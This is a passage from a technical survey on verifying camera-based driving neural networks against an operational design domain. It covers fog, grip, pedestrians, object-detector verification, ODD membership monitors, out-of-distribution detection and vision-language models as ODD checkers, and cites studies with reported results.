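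Short gaps also produce states in which no controller can guarantee safety. At 70 km/h, the assumptions of Prebet and colleagues require a gap of 25 m, so a gap of 5 m is far too short. The engineer can divide the region at the required gap and verify that the network keeps the car in a safe state above it and brakes as hard as possible below it, which at least makes a collision less severe. The claim should mention both parts of the region, because the ODD includes both.

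Flow is even less directly related to the network's input. It equals density times mean speed, so 20 vehicles per km at 70 km/h give 1,400 vehicles per hour, or one every 2.6 seconds past a fixed point. A single camera frame can't show flow because it captures only one instant. A planner that receives speeds could estimate the flow around it, but an hourly figure also includes vehicles that passed long ago. A limit on flow also doesn't limit density, because flow is zero in a standing traffic jam even though the road is full. The problem is worse for traffic volume, which is usually a count over a longer period such as a day.

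For the braking network, the density line should therefore remain a condition for driving. The query must specify how many vehicles are in view and a range of distances for each.

### Vehicles and people in camera images

Given a 3D model of a car, the image depends on the car's distance, sideways position and heading. Each can be specified as a range, and a renderer or a learned generator can turn the values into images. The car's paint can vary too. If reflections are ignored, the car's pixel values are proportional to the brightness of the paint, so a linear layer in front of the network can reproduce them.

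The computation required grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Abstract rendering would need 1.25 million pieces to cover one car's positions in a short strip of road, and about 1.6 trillion to cover two cars placed independently in such strips, even with each car's heading and colour fixed.

Numerical ranges cannot describe the appearance of every possible vehicle. A developer can collect 500 models of cars and lorries and run a verification query for each, but the next vehicle on the road may be a trailer carrying a boat or a van lying on its side. The ODD permits both because it limits the number of vehicles but not their appearance. People are even harder to describe, because joint angles can specify a pose, but there is no comparable description for clothing, umbrellas, prams and luggage.

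Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a general problem. A specification should cover only the inputs the network will receive in use, but in most cases nobody can define that set exactly. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training images. For pedestrians, this union consists of slightly altered images of people already in the training data.

A single image does not show what an agent intends to do. A person standing beside the crash barrier may be waiting for a recovery truck or about to run across the road, and the pixels can be the same in both cases. The input region cannot separate these cases, so the property must require the same response to both. If it requires braking, the car will often brake for people who stay where they are.

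A special vehicle may also be hard to recognise from one frame. An ambulance's flashing light can be dark when the frame is captured, and an ambulance approaching from behind is outside a forward camera's view.

### Verification of object detectors

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it detects in an image. Because this output is more complicated than a braking score, researchers have mostly kept the input region simple.

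The 2025 verification contest included a version of the YOLOv2 object detector in which the contributors had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it takes 52-by-52-pixel colour images and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, or 845 in total. Each query starts from one image and allows a bounded change to its pixels. The property holds if at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence.

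Image size is a serious limit for driving. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 50 m away appears 36 pixels wide. Shrinking the camera's image from 1,040 pixels wide to 52 leaves the car less than two pixels wide.

A braking system also has to know where the object is. *VerifIoU* (2024), a study of runway detection, assesses location using intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It calculates bounds on this ratio as the pixels vary around a given image. The ratio is 1 for identical boxes and about 0.67 if one box has moved sideways by a fifth of its width. Bounding the whole ratio at once worked better than bounding each arithmetic step separately. The method handles one box per image and leaves out non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes for the same object. A motorway scene with several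 vehicles needs that step.

*ROSAR* (2024) applies similar properties to YOLOX, a larger detector, on sonar images. A property fails if a small change to the pixels makes a predicted box lose its class or drops its score below a threshold. According to *ROSAR*, formally verifying realistically sized detectors is usually infeasible with limited computing resources, and searching for adversarial examples is often more efficient, though the search cannot prove that none exist.

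All three use norm balls or similar small regions around existing images. The object in the image therefore keeps its type, place and pose, and no dynamic attribute of the ODD varies. Such a proof does not cover the same car 10 m further away, or another car in the same place.

### Excluding pedestrians

The sample ODD's last traffic entry is N = 0, meaning no pedestrians. This is the easiest entry for the verifier, because the engineer only has to leave images of pedestrians out of the input region. A planner's object list doesn't need a pedestrian type.

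If the input constraints exclude pedestrians, the proof doesn't cover what the network does when one appears on the road. Suppose two braking networks give the same output for every image without a pedestrian, but only one brakes for pedestrians. Both pass the same verification queries, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the one that brakes.

The system also has to notice when it leaves its ODD, which for this entry means detecting a pedestrian. The exclusion seemed to make this task unnecessary, and the detector has to work on images that the proof does not cover.

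A handover to the driver would be too slow. At 70 km/h, the car reaches a person 50 m ahead in 2.6 seconds, so the system has to brake itself, whether or not the ODD includes pedestrians.

BSI's category of vulnerable road users can include cyclists, horse riders, people on mobility scooters and motorcyclists. A developer who widens the entry from "no pedestrians" to "no vulnerable road users" would therefore exclude motorcycles, which use motorways legally and in large numbers. Under "no pedestrians", motorcycles remain inside the ODD, and the evidence has to include them.

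A better ODD entry would be "roads on which pedestrians are prohibited", a condition already in BSI's description of motorways. With this wording, as in Shakeri's example, people on the carriageway remain inside the ODD. The developer can verify braking for a few modelled pedestrians over ranges of distance and position, but has to rely on track tests and recorded data for all others.

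## Dealing with attributes that leave no trace in the image

The entry "roads on which pedestrians are prohibited" specifies a legal fact rather than whether people are present, which a camera can record. If a government opened a motorway to pedestrians, a photograph of the empty road would look the same the next day. "Motorway" and "satellite positioning available" in the sample ODD have the same problem, as do the limits on wind and temperature in other ODDs.

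### Two tests for a trace

Two questions establish whether an attribute has a counterpart in the pixels:

1. Does changing the attribute alone change the image? All other world variables and everything in ξ must keep their values. Driving out of a geofence changes the view because the car has moved, but redrawing the geofence around a parked car changes no pixel.
2. Can an engineer read the attribute's value off the image? This works only if any two permitted situations that give the same image also have the same value, or nearly the same.

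| Attribute | Does changing it alone change the image? | Can an engineer read its value off the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog density | yes | roughly |
| Black ice | hardly | no |
| Satellite positioning, mobile coverage | no | no |
| Road class, geofence | no | no, but context often allows a good guess |

The answer for fog is only "roughly" because the true brightness of the objects is usually unknown, as with the posts in smoke. According to the Met Office, Britain's weather service, black ice is a thin, clear layer that lets the road show through, and people often mistake it for a wet surface. When a wet road freezes, it can lose most of its grip while its image hardly changes.

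An attribute has no pixel-level counterpart if changing it alone doesn't change the image, or changes it so little that camera noise or a harmless difference, such as a wet road, could explain the change. The same image can then occur with several values of the attribute, so the image alone doesn't determine which value is correct. People still guess road classes correctly from photographs because motorways usually have wide lanes, crash barriers and large signs, but these guesses rely on correlations that the camera's physics doesn't guarantee.

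Limiting an attribute that leaves no trace in the image removes no images from the image set X. In the sample ODD, X is the same with or without satellite positioning, so a proof over X holds in both cases. The attribute can still matter for safety, because it may change which output is correct (and therefore the property P) or how the car moves after the network gives its output.

### Connectivity, zones and legal limits

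BSI divides connectivity into communication, with other vehicles or with infrastructure, and positioning by satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo. Both affect the components that use the signal, but not a network that brakes based on its own camera image. Positioning places the car on its map, and some systems also need commands from a dispatcher, for which BSI calls data quality and latency essential. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 10 m further if a stop command arrives half a second late. Teleoperation research treats the connection as part of the ODD, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) counts it as one of several components.

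Interference zones show why a visible stand-in for an invisible attribute is unreliable. ISO lists urban canyons, overhead wires and dense foliage as examples. A camera can record tall buildings, but the signal may still reach a receiver between them, and a faulty receiver can lose the signal in open country.

Geofences, regions and legal zones matter because of the rules that apply inside them. In the template by Skoglund and colleagues, the region is a text label, "Sweden", and the direction of travel is a choice between right-hand and left-hand traffic with no default. On an empty two-way road, a steering network should keep right in Sweden and left in Britain. If the image is the same in both countries, no network that receives only the image can meet both requirements. Adding a map may not be enough, because the direction of traffic on some roads changes with the time of day or the day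 of the week, as ISO points out.

Speed limits are easier to handle. If a network can read a sign from 50 m away and the signs stand 2 km apart, 97.5% of the images along the road show no readable limit. A network that chose the car's speed from single images could still keep it within the legal limit by always assuming the lowest one, but the car would often travel far too slowly. Driving systems usually solve this by remembering the last sign or looking up the limit on a map. For a braking network, the legal limit matters only because it affects how fast the car and the surrounding traffic travel.

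### Wind and air temperature

Wind pushes the car sideways, so it mainly affects steering. The Capri trial's ODD in BSI's annex permits wind of up to 15 m/s, a near gale on the Beaufort scale. *Seeing the Wind* (2019) predicts wind speed from videos of objects that move in it, so wind leaves a trace in video if something in view can flap or sway. A single frame contains much less evidence of wind, since a leaning tree may have grown that way. In a proof about steering, wind belongs in the equations of motion as a sideways force with an upper bound. If wind shakes the camera, the blur layer can represent that effect once someone has measured the shake.

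Air temperature affects tyres, brakes and batteries, and a hot image sensor produces more noise. ISO gives temperature its own clause under weather, whereas BSI's 2020 text only mentions it in a note as something developers may add. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), a simplified version of the ISO scheme, drops both wind and temperature and keeps the conditions that affect sight and vehicle dynamics. Dropping wind is doubtful, because gusts also affect vehicle dynamics.

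Researchers can estimate temperature from images to some extent. *Sunrise or Sunset* (2017) describes experiments with ten fixed webcams, using one image a day at 11 a.m. over two years, the first year for training and the second for testing. The original aim was to turn each camera into a crude temperature sensor with an algorithm specific to its scene. *Visual Weather Temperature Prediction* (2018) trained a neural network to estimate temperature from a single image. Such estimates presumably rely on snow, leaves and seasonal light, which can't distinguish −6°C from −4°C on a dry road.

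*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* gives the example of a landing system that should work from −5°C to 40°C, in mist or bright sun. It suggests translating such weather conditions into ranges of image contrast and brightness, and requires a rationale for the translation. The fog formula provides a rationale for mist, but there is none for the temperature range, because a clear day at −5°C can have the same contrast and brightness as a clear day at 20°C.

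### Surface grip

Grip has the largest effect on the braking network. A car that brakes as hard as the road allows needs a distance of

v²/(2μg),

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Typical values come from an optical road sensor that Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data*, used in Finland: 0.82 on dry roads, 0.35 on snow and 0.1 on ice. If we treat these as friction coefficients, the car needs 24 m to stop from 70 km/h on a dry road, 55 m on snow and 193 m on ice.

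The correct output for a stationary car 100 m ahead therefore depends on grip, which the image may not show. On ice, the network should already be braking. At 193 m, the stationary car is only nine pixels wide in the camera used earlier, and in fog at the ODD's limit only 2% of its light reaches the camera. We cannot expect a camera network to handle that combination, so the sample ODD needs to specify a minimum grip.

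Cameras can recognise some slippery surfaces. Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, trained a network to predict an optical sensor's grip reading from windscreen camera images, with a mean error of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. They stress that this reading is not the friction coefficient, which also depends on the tyre. Worn summer tyres and new winter tyres give different braking distances on the same snow, but the image doesn't show which tyres the car has.

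Maanpää and colleagues predicted grip for every pixel of the road. Much of the accuracy came from telling dry roads from snowy ones, and in one example the model missed the low grip of an area under deep water. It performed better with lidar and a thermal camera than with an ordinary camera alone. Even the optical sensor that supplied the reference values is probably accurate to no better than 0.1. An error of 0.15 matters a great deal on slippery roads. If the true grip is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.35, the car needs 96 m to stop instead of the expected 55 m.

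The wheels provide a more direct measurement of friction, but usually too late. Ojala explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) that friction generally becomes observable only at the limit of the tyres' grip. A car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² without slipping shows only that μ is at least 0.2. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) detects slip without a camera by comparing the commanded speed with the speed measured by lidar, and takes the highest acceleration reached without slipping as the friction estimate. This method suits racing better than quiet motorway driving because racing cars often approach the limit of grip.

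Ojala's own method estimates friction after the drive. It selects the moments when a tyre slipped strongly, divides the horizontal force on the tyre by the load it carried, and fits a curve of friction along the route. Connected cars could share the resulting friction maps, but the first car to reach a patch of ice would still have no warning. Ojala has tested the method only in simulation.

Air temperature is a poor substitute for any of these. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's page *Watch out for black ice* explains that black ice forms when the air is warmer than the road surface. An ODD that requires air above 0°C can therefore include icy roads.

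### Four ways to handle them

A developer can have another component check the attribute, as in the aviation procedure of Kaakai and colleagues. This is the natural choice when the attribute can be measured directly. A satellite receiver reports whether it has a position, and a map gives the road class, region and speed limit. The developer needs separate evidence that the check is reliable, because maps go out of date and a position error of 10 m can place a car on the service road beside the motorway. The check can also depend on another ODD entry. For example, a car that loses its satellite position may soon be unable to confirm that it is still on a motorway.

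Leaving the attribute free means that the proof must hold for all its values. If the attribute is positioning, this places no stricter requirement on the braking network, because the correct output stays the same. If the correct output changes with the attribute, the network has to satisfy the strictest requirement. With grip left free between 0.1 and 0.82, the braking network would have to brake for every stationary car within 193 m, which is 169 m earlier than necessary on a dry road. For the steering network on the empty two-way road, leaving the country free makes the query impossible to satisfy.

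Separate proofs for separate values avoid this conflict if the system learns the value from another source and can act on it. The developer could set one braking distance for dry roads and another for snow, prove each setting for the lowest grip in its class, and let a road sensor choose between them. If the network has only one setting, separate proofs still show the grip below which that setting is inadequate. Suppose the developer can prove that the network brakes for stationary cars up to 60 m away. A car that brakes at once from 70 km/h needs a grip of at least 0.32 to stop within that distance. The ODD can state this minimum, which excludes ice and leaves almost no margin on snow.

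When the vehicle cannot check an attribute and the proof cannot cover it, the developer has to state an assumption about it in the safety argument, the document that explains why the system is safe enough to use. Black ice is a likely example, since the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR, 2022) lists it among the conditions that vehicle sensors cannot detect directly and for which vehicles need information from the infrastructure. Assuming that the road is not icy is weak because nobody is responsible for making it true. A stronger assumption is that the road operator reports surface temperatures below 2°C and the service then stops, because someone is responsible for acting and a reviewer can ask how often the report comes too late.

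For the sample ODD, the braking query can leave positioning unconstrained while the receiver monitors it. The road type should be checked against the map, and the new grip limit needs both a road sensor and a stated assumption about ice.

### Labels and shortcuts

Datasets often label the conditions of recording, and these labels can make an attribute look covered when it is not. For example, a dataset might contain 100,000 road images, half labelled "positioning available" and half "positioning lost". The attribute changes no pixels, so the second half adds no test of the camera network related to positioning, and none of the images shows how the rest of the vehicle behaves when the signal disappears.

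Broad labels cause a similar error. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* assumes that a system able to drive on a type of road can also handle the markings, edges, signs and surfaces usual for that type. This assumption is convenient for comparing products, but in a safety claim it would treat the label "motorway" as evidence that the system can handle worn markings, even if nobody has tested it on them.

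A network can also learn to use the context that happens to accompany a label. A steering network trained on roads in Queensland, with palm trees and left-hand traffic, and in Sweden, with spruces and right-hand traffic, may learn to keep left when an image contains palm trees. It could make no errors on new images from those two places but steer to the wrong side on an empty, palm-lined road in Spain. Swapping the trees in otherwise identical images would reveal the fault, but a proof based on scenes from Queensland would not, because every image in its input region still contains the palms.

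Maanpää and colleagues kept training and test locations apart, but images from the same days could appear in both sets, so the model might have learned to infer each day's general grip from its light. They therefore also tested it on three separate drives. With the ordinary camera alone, the typical error rose from 0.059 on the main test set to between 0.10 and 0.15. On two of the drives, the error was about as large as the spread of the grip values, so always predicting the drive's average grip would have done about as well. Reliance on each day's light would explain the increase, but so would the limited variety of the training data.

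### The whole taxonomy in one table

The table below sorts the main attributes of ISO 34503, with some subdivisions from BSI's 2020 taxonomy. The classification applies to a network that receives one frame from a forward visible-light camera, plus the car's own speed as a separate number. The braking network of the sample ODD receives only the image, so the car's own speed moves to "none", apart from a little motion blur. For a planner that receives a list of objects, the positions and speeds of other vehicles would move to "input".

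The five classes are:

- input: the attribute is a number that the network receives, so the ODD's limit is a bound on it
- formula: an equation gives the changed pixels of a base scene
- model: a renderer or learned generator produces the images
- examples: only individual recorded or generated images are available, and the evidence comes from tests
- none: the attribute has no pixel-level counterpart

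| Attribute | Class | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Geofenced areas, regions | none | map and position needed |
| School zones, work zones | none | signs or cones may be in view |
| Interference zones | none | buildings and trees are only a hint |
| Road type | none | often guessable |
| Curves, gradients | model | one scene at a time |
| Lane width | model | exact for flat markings |
| Condition of lane markings | examples | pixel bounds possible for worn paint in a known place |
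| Lane type, direction of travel | none | markings and traffic give hints |
| Speed limit | none | unless a sign is in view |
| Signs | model | examples only for dirt and damage |
| Road edge: lines, barriers | model | known shapes only |
| Road edge: grass, snowbanks | examples | no fixed shape |
| Surface type and damage | examples | new damage can take any shape |
| Wet or snow-covered surface | examples | reflections and snow cover vary |
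| Icy surface, grip | none | snow is visible, clear ice hardly |
| Junctions | model | one layout at a time |
| Bridges, tunnels, toll plazas | model | one structure at a time |
| Buildings, vegetation | examples | reconstruction possible for known places |
| Roadworks | examples | layouts change from day to day |
| Air temperature | none | season and snow give hints |
| Wind | none | some trace in video |
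| Rainfall, snowfall | examples | formula for the loss of visibility |
| Fog, smoke, dust | formula | depth needed; smoke and fine dust also shift colours |
| Light level | formula | covers a range of exposures, not lux |
| Sun elevation | model | tiny simulated images so far |
| Cloud cover | examples | separate base scenes |
| Connectivity, positioning | none | receiver reports its own state |
| Traffic density | model | only as a number of vehicles in view |
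| Traffic volume and flow | none | one frame shows one instant |
| Cars and lorries of known shape | model | distance, position and heading as ranges |
| Pedestrians, animals, special vehicles | examples | a few modelled cases possible |
| Own speed | input | bound after conversion to the network's scale |

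## Checking whether a given image lies inside the domain

A proof about an input region is useful on the road only if the vehicle can check whether the current image lies in that region. For some systems, this check only requires comparing each input value with its bounds. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters at 25 time steps, half a second apart. Its ODD consists of a lower and an upper bound on each parameter. The membership test compares all 350 input values with these bounds and marks the output as invalid if any value lies outside them.

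For a fog proof about one base scene, a similar test could search for the β between 0 and 0.02 whose computed image is closest to the camera image, and accept the camera image if no pixel differs by more than the allowance δ. But at 70 km/h and 20 images a second, the car moves about a metre between images, so the next image shows a different view and fails. A test this strict would reject nearly every image from inside the ODD, so researchers have tried looser tests based on trained classifiers, recorded data or general-purpose AI models, all of which can give wrong answers.

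### A classifier on the network's last layers

Nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as constraints on pixels, but people can easily label images that show it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used such labels to define an input region. They studied an Audi network that receives a camera image and outputs the next point the car should steer towards, and wanted to prove that it never suggests steering left on a right-hand bend. The method has four steps:

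1. People label the training images as showing the bend or not.
2. Engineers train a small classifier to reproduce these labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers.
3. They record the lowest and highest value that each of these neurons takes over the training images.
4. A verifier searches these ranges for neuron values at which the classifier reports a bend and the remaining layers steer left.

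If the verifier finds none, no image that keeps the neurons within their recorded ranges can produce both results. The verifier processes only the last few layers, so the method is practical for networks with millions of neurons.

Separate ranges for each neuron can be too loose. If two neurons took the values (0.1, 0.2) on one training image and (0.6, 0.7) on another, their ranges also allow (0.6, 0.2). Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. In this example the difference is always 0.1, which rules out (0.6, 0.2).

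The proof assumes that every image from inside the ODD keeps the neurons within their recorded ranges. The car can check this while driving and raise a warning when a value falls outside its range. The proof also assumes that the classifier recognises the bend correctly in every image, including unlabelled ones. No on-board check can confirm this second assumption.

To allow for classifier errors, Cheng and colleagues use γ, the probability that an image shows the bend but the classifier misses it. They then claim the property with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images. This figure can overstate how many bends the proof covers. If 2% of all images show sharp right-hand bends and the classifier misses a quarter of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, yet the proof leaves out a quarter of the bends. The miss rate among bends would be more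 informative. Reporting a bend on a straight road only enlarges the region and makes the proof harder.

Cheng and colleagues used recordings from a section of the German A9 motorway to prove, under these assumptions, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect a weakness in the network itself.

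For some properties, the researchers could not build a usable classifier. Their classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes was about as accurate as a coin toss. They think this happens because a network's last layers discard information that its output does not depend on. This is a problem for checking an ODD because developers train a braking network so that permitted fog and rain do not change its output. The better they succeed, the less information about fog and rain may remain in those layers. Developers could attach the classifier to an earlier layer, but the verifier would then have to process more of the network.

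*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) avoids the loss of information by training a separate network on the images themselves, for instance to recognise stop signs. The verifier then has to prove that the driving network slows down whenever the recognition network detects a stop sign. Developers should train the two networks on different data, because otherwise both may make the same systematic errors. The verifier has to process both networks from the pixels onwards, and its search includes meaningless pixel patterns that the recognition network classifies as stop signs.

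### Conditions written in words

Both methods need labelled images for every new condition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors, and gives similar vectors to an image and a caption that describes it. To represent the concept "wheels", Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of several captions that mention wheels. They then fit a linear function plus a constant to convert the late-layer values of the network under test into CLIP's vectors.

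An engineer can now require, for example, that wheels are more strongly present than ears in any image that the network classifies as a truck. Let z be the vector of the image, and a and b the vectors of the two concepts, scaled to length 1. CLIP measures similarity by the angle between vectors, so the condition becomes

z·a > z·b, or z·(a − b) > 0.

This is a linear constraint on z, and therefore also on the network's late-layer values, so verifiers can handle it well.

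The result depends on how accurately the fitted function reproduces CLIP's vectors, and on whether CLIP's representation of a concept matches what the engineer means by it. Mangal and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for ten everyday classes. For an ODD, the method could express "more foggy than clear" but not a visibility of 150 m. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), uses the same kind of concept comparison for statistical analysis and monitoring during operation instead of formal proof.

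### Deriving the domain from recorded data

A membership test can also start from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state, a short list of numbers such as altitude and speed, as the centre of a smooth bump. The bump has height 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state, the program reads off its height under every bump and combines them:

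α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N).

If a state has heights of 0.6 and 0.5 under two bumps and all other bumps are too far away to matter, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold so that it excludes at most a chosen share, such as 10%, of the recorded states that they kept out of the construction. If they also have examples from outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby bumps until α is low at each example.

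Christensen and colleagues tried this on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known ODDs, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. With the 10% setting, more than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% and 46% of the test states that were inside, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the domain. A vehicle using this test would rarely continue outside its ODD but would often stop unnecessarily.

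The method did better than a convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains all the data. In a region that the researchers had deliberately removed from one dataset, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points and the method wrongly accepted 4%. Adding examples from that region, labelled as outside the domain, reduced the 4% to 0.55%.

For the sample ODD, the states could consist of measured visibility, rain, sun elevation and speed, and the result would show which combinations occur. The method does not suit camera images, because the distance between two pixel arrays is a poor measure of how much the road scenes differ. Shifting the view sideways by a few pixels can change more values than adding a distant pedestrian. A learned detector might work on images, but Christensen and colleagues leave such detectors out because each would need its own training, safety evidence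 and ODD. They also warn that their method finds where data are dense, which can include dangerous conditions that someone happened to record.

### Asking a vision-language model

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so a developer could give one the camera image and a list of ODD terms. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, without training them for the task. They collected ten images, mostly taken by day, for each of 232 concepts based partly on the ISO taxonomy. The table gives recall, the share of images in which the model named the labelled concept. Results are available only by category, not for each attribute. "Trigger conditions" are circumstances that can impair perception, such as signs that are hard to read.

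| Category | Concepts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 55 | 68% | 72% | 62% | 46% |
| Scenery | 96 | 74% | 75% | 68% | 51% |
| Signs | 27 | 74% | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| Trigger conditions | 42 | 69% | 72% | 65% | 26% |
| Weather | 12 | 72% | 69% | 77% | 32% |
| All | 232 | 72% | 73% | 67% | 45% |

The weather row covers only 120 images, so Llama's five-point lead over GPT-4o amounts to about six images. Each image has just one label, even if it shows several concepts, so the test cannot measure false alarms. In a second test on street photographs with fewer and broader categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled objects, and 82% of its reports were correct.

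The wording of the request mattered more than the choice between the two best models. With a plain list of all the terms, GPT-4o reached a recall of 40%. It reached 73% when Ünal and colleagues split the list among five "experts" and told each to reason in steps. This took about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions per image. They consider this recall too low for an onboard monitor, where a missed violation could let the system start in unsuitable conditions, but they recommend the method for checking a route in advance, when people can correct its errors.

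That study did not cover moving objects. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o listed every traffic object in an image and invented none 23% of the time, while GPT-4.5-preview did so 29% of the time.

Smaller models could more easily run in a car, but they can also be biased towards answering yes. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, put yes-or-no driving questions to six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best model answered 78% correctly in the weather part of the test, with 93% at night but only 71% in rain. Moondream, the smallest, was right 76% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 47% when it was no. When asked whether a scene lies within the ODD, a model with this bias will approve many scenes that it should reject.

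When Gangisetty and colleagues changed only the weather in a picture, the models often failed to adjust their answers, and they answered confidently even without a picture. On questions containing "not", their accuracy was close to chance. A developer checking the entry "no pedestrians" should therefore ask whether a pedestrian is present and reverse the answer in ordinary code.

Models more capable than any in these studies already exist, and they would probably achieve higher accuracy. None of the studies tested whether a model can distinguish visibility of 140 m from 160 m, which is a different task from recognising fog. No model, however accurate, can determine an attribute from an image that contains no evidence of it.

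### Outside the ODD or unlike the training data

Many monitors compare a new input with the network's training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and its result can differ from that of an ODD check.

An image might show a lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade on a dry motorway that satisfies every entry of the sample ODD. If the training set contains nothing similar, the image is inside the ODD but out of distribution. An image of an ordinary sunny motorway with 3.5 m lanes is outside the ODD, which requires 3.7 m. But if the training set includes thousands of images from such roads, a detector that compares the image with the training data will accept it.

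Training sets often contain images from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a runway-detection dataset against the range of aircraft positions and angles in their landing system's ODD. 64% were within that range, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

They then built three monitors and tested them on 2,212 new images:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's measured position and attitude with the permitted ranges.
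- The out-of-distribution monitor calculates four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- The model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making an error. It checks whether internal values stay within ranges recorded during correct detections, much like the check that Cheng and colleagues proposed.

Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. All figures in the table are shares of the full test set.

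| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that the remaining images were hardly more reliable. Of the images that passed all three, about 18% still contained an error. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

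Adding artificial fog showed why the monitors need to be separate. This system's ODD excludes fog, but its ODD monitor received only position and attitude, so it could not detect the violation. In the densest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95% of the images and missed errors on 1.2%. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed errors on 33% of the images, because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measures.

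Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, instead assign the task of noticing an ODD exit to out-of-distribution detection. Their example is a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign probably differs from everything in the training data, so the approach should work there. It would fail on the motorway with 3.5 m lanes, so a separate ODD monitor is safer wherever a sensor or map can supply the value.

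Resemblance to the training data also does not establish that a particular network will be right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the usual evaluation of out-of-distribution detectors does not depend on the network. Two networks trained on the same images share a training distribution but may make errors on different images. Cheng (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, adds that many leading detectors are themselves learned, and that good benchmark scores cannot support a safety claim unless developers design and verify the detector for the intended operating domain. The detector's own domain has to extend beyond the ODD because its task is to recognise images from outside the ODD.

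### The network's actual domain

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, question whether these checks should start from a description written by people. They argue that for a conventional component, engineers can design for a temperature range, a sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the same way as the designers. A neural network responds to arrays of numbers and lacks this understanding. Its actual domain, the set of inputs it handles correctly, can therefore have gaps where no person would expect them.

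They mention a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They think that making the ODD more precise, or adding training data and unusual test cases, would close a few gaps but encourage false confidence. They want developers to put more effort into examining the trained network and describing its actual domain. Engineers could then use other parts of the system to protect against the gaps, and retrain only where a gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy.

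The landing experiment gives this some support. Based on the shares in the table, the network made errors on about 22% of the images outside its ODD and 20% of those inside. The boundary engineers had drawn made little difference to its reliability, at least for one small detector on synthetic images. More surprisingly, a network in the DeepCert study failed to recognise a lorry in thin haze but recognised it in denser haze.

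Images that people consider similar can also affect a network differently. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to imitate the CARLA simulator's fog with the standard fog formula. In the road area, the formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the simulator's images, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the computed fog than to the simulated fog. They abandoned the formula. CARLA's fog is also a model, so the experiment does not establish which version is closer to real fog. The result does mean that an engineer comparing computed fog with photographs should compare the network's outputs as well as the pixels.

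The human description is still useful in ways that a list of neuron ranges could not be. According to Ünal and colleagues, some countries, including Germany, legally require compliance with the ODD, and a regulator has to be able to read what it approves. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the manufacturer supplies the ODD and the operator keeps the system within it. A driver can follow the instruction "do not use in fog below 150 m", but not a limit for the 17th neuron. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires developers to sample data from a well-defined and validated ODD, and the team recording the images needs the description to know which roads and weather to look for.

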